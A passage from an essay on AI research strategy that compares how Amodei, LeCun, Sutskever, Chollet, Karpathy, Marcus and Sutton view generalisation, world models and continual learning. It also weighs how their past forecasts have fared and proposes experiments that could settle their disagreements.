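Because the model predicts summaries rather than pixels, it can leave out details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. Developers have to stop the networks from giving every scene the same summary, which would make the loss zero and the model useless. To plan, the system predicts the result of many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the summary of the goal.

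Meta tested the idea with V-JEPA 2 (2025) while LeCun was there. It trained the model on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in laboratories new to the model then picked up and placed unfamiliar objects with a success rate of 65–80%. That is a strong result from so little robot data, although the tasks were simple.

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that language models excel at predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is far less predictable. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) also quotes him as saying that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can and no car can drive itself everywhere. Most of the past year's gains don't count against his position, because he accepts that language models succeed at code and mathematics.

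### Sutskever, Chollet, Karpathy and Marcus: something is missing

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and co-founded OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a friend who practises for 100 hours and has a better feel for the subject. He suspects that companies choose RL environments with benchmarks in mind, which would explain why models are less useful than their scores suggest.

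He also divided the field's history into periods, which *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises as an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and another age of research from 2026. He later clarified that more scaling would keep bringing improvements, but something important would still be missing. He expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years.

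François Chollet built the ARC-AGI tests around the difference between having a skill and acquiring one efficiently. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can train a system to do almost any task well with enough data, so a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence. He wants to combine neural networks with a search over programs, so that a system can assemble new solutions to new problems.

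Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, is the closest of the four to Amodei. He expects language models to remain the core of future systems. In October 2025 he told Patel that useful general agents were about a decade away, because models still lacked several abilities, including remembering what they learn from day to day. Like Ord, he objects that in RL a model learns very little from one score at the end of a long attempt.

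Gary Marcus has argued since before deep learning became popular that neural networks don't apply abstract rules reliably. He wants hybrid systems that combine networks with explicit symbols and rules. Sutskever is looking for a better way for networks to learn, so he and Marcus could agree that current models generalise badly and still recommend different research.

### How their earlier forecasts have fared

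Amodei's forecasts about software have mostly held up. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. In February 2026 he told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and among many of its customers, though he called it a very weak criterion. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude's share of the company's merged code was over 80% in May. The two figures may count different things, but since the later one is lower, he seems to have declared success too early.

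On another measure he was too cautious. In the same interview he estimated that coding models were speeding up the company's progress by 15–20%, up from about 5% six months before. METR's October estimate of the acceleration implies a speed-up nearer 80%, if AI use explains most of it. Outsiders also underestimated the effect. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thezvi notes, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

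Whether AI progress is ahead of or behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, depends heavily on the measure. According to thezvi, METR's findings at Anthropic put AI research several months ahead of the scenario. According to Naam, the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks that agents can do reliably by more than 100 times. A hundredfold gap would take fewer than seven doublings to close, or less than three years if task lengths double every five months. But the length of tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time has barely grown.

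Several predictions by critics of language models have failed. In January 2022 LeCun said that no model trained on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. He also argued that a model's chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with the answer's length, yet reasoning models do better when they write more. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. His complaint about reliability has held up better than the claim in his title. He can also fairly claim that a language model that runs code is a hybrid system, although the model learned to use the code and nobody built the rules into it.

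In January 2026 Karpathy wrote that he had gone from about 80% manual coding in November to about 80% coding through agents in December. The agents improved faster than his tone in the October interview suggested, though that doesn't refute his ten-year forecast.

Sutskever's division of AI progress into ages of scaling and research is harder to judge. OpenAI's pretraining sped up in 2026, the year he said research would take over from scaling, but the company credits both computing and research, so both sides can cite the speedup as evidence.

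### Does training in one field help in others?

Amodei says Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks a program can verify to tasks it can't, but he gave Patel no measurement. Sutskever expects little such generalization. The published experiments, mostly on small models, fit Sutskever's view somewhat better. Performance outside the training field improved modestly on average and sometimes fell.

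One way to compare the positions is a transfer ratio, the gain on an untrained kind of task divided by the gain on the trained kind. For Xi's 7-billion-parameter agents, each trained in a single environment, the ratio was 3.4/41, or about 8%. Amodei's analogy with GPT-2 implies that the ratio should rise with the number of kinds of environment, perhaps steeply after some point. Pachocki's account implies that it should depend more on the quality of the base model.

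A company could test both ideas by training copies of a strong and a weak base model in, say, 5, 20 and 80 kinds of environment, then testing them all on work that none had practised. If the ratio stayed near 8% throughout, Amodei would have to give up the analogy. If it rose towards one half, Sutskever's claim that models generalise far worse than people would be much harder to defend. Leading companies probably have some of this evidence, but they haven't published it.

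### Can breadth make up for weak transfer?

A model with poor transfer could still be very useful if its developers trained it on most of the work that people want done. Sutton and Javed think this can't succeed, because there are endlessly many things to learn. Patel raised a similar objection with Amodei, asking why companies pay for environments that teach models to use Slack or a web browser if the models can learn on the fly.

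How much work an AI can learn to do by training on more kinds of task depends on how work is distributed among them. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of task, and the $k$-th most common kind takes up a share of all work proportional to $1/k$. The 1,000 most common kinds then make up 62% of the work, but covering 90% takes about 30,000. In this invented example, training on common tasks could transform many jobs and still leave a long list of rare ones. Since language models can write training environments, training on 30,000 kinds may be practical if a program can check the results.

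Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 games were meant to resist this kind of preparation, yet the best score by a leading model reached almost 100% within six months. There is now little reason to think that leading models generally lack the skill to learn new rules, at least in small games with fixed rules. Chollet and those who agree with him can still suspect that the model was trained on similar games. A high score on the next version, from a model that finished training before that version was released, would answer that suspicion.

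Apple's robot-arm results are evidence against LeCun's doubts about whether language models can handle the physical world. But the general models in those tests had learned from images as well as text, and they were very slow, so he can still reasonably disagree. That would be harder if a robot run by such a model learned an unfamiliar household job in an afternoon and did it at human speed. To support his own position, LeCun needs a world model that beats the best language-model controllers on the same tasks.

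### Must a system keep learning on the job?

Patel gave the example of his video editors, who spend months learning his taste and his audience's. He finds that a language model makes a reasonable first attempt but has no comparable way to improve. Amodei replied that a model can read a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks, and that coding agents already learn a project by reading its files. Patel pointed out that most jobs have no written record as complete as a codebase.

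A long context probably won't be enough by itself. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, which would fill about 20 million tokens at that rate. An agent would therefore have to condense what it learns into notes.

Sutton says that notes can't be enough, however many a model keeps, because its parameters "never change" after training and it can't form new concepts as it works. The usual reason for freezing the parameters is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method his group published in 2024. It keeps resetting a few rarely used units in a network so they can learn something new. The published experiments mainly showed that the method preserves a network's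 ability to learn new tasks, which is a different problem from remembering old ones. They also used networks far smaller than today's language models.

Amodei expects AI to have most of its economic effect without continual learning. He also said there was a "good chance" that companies would solve continual learning within a year or two, a forecast that runs to 2027 or 2028. So far, notes have helped agents a great deal on repeated robot tasks, but some shop-running agents kept making the same mistakes even with their records available.

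A direct test would put an agent with fixed parameters in one ordinary job for six months and compare its improvement with that of new employees. If the agent improved as much as they did, Sutton's central claim would be wrong. If it levelled off after a few weeks while a copy that updated its parameters kept improving, Amodei would have to treat continual learning as a requirement.

### Can developers train judgement without quick feedback?

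Amodei's main doubt is about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He told Patel that he was "almost certain" there was a reliable path to such abilities. If he is wrong, he said, models will master everything that can be checked but generalise only partly to the rest.

Silver and Sutton would wait for real consequences and learn from them. The obvious difficulty is delay, which Sutton's own field has a standard way to handle. The agent learns a value function $V(s)$, an estimate of the total future reward from state $s$, and then learns from changes in that estimate before the final result arrives:

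$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose an agent handling a contract dispute estimates the chance of a good settlement at 0.6. After it sends an aggressive letter, the estimate falls to 0.4. With no reward yet and $\gamma = 1$, the signal is −0.2, and the agent can learn from the letter immediately instead of months later. Sutskever also thinks value functions could make RL much more efficient, and suggests that human emotions play a similar role.

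AlphaGo learned its estimate from 30 million finished games. No comparable record exists for contract disputes, and a mission to Mars has no earlier examples. Amodei hopes that a sense of what will work carries over from other fields, so this again depends on transfer.

The evidence so far is mixed. Professionals often prefer models' reports and spreadsheets to those of human experts, even though no program can fully check such work. But none of the evaluations that models designed for METR were useful to its staff, and designing evaluations is much closer to the models' training than writing a novel or negotiating. Amodei's case would be far stronger if a model that had never practised designing evaluations produced some that METR adopted. If models instead improved rapidly on checkable work for a few more years without such a success, that would suggest they generalise only partially, which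 he thinks unlikely.
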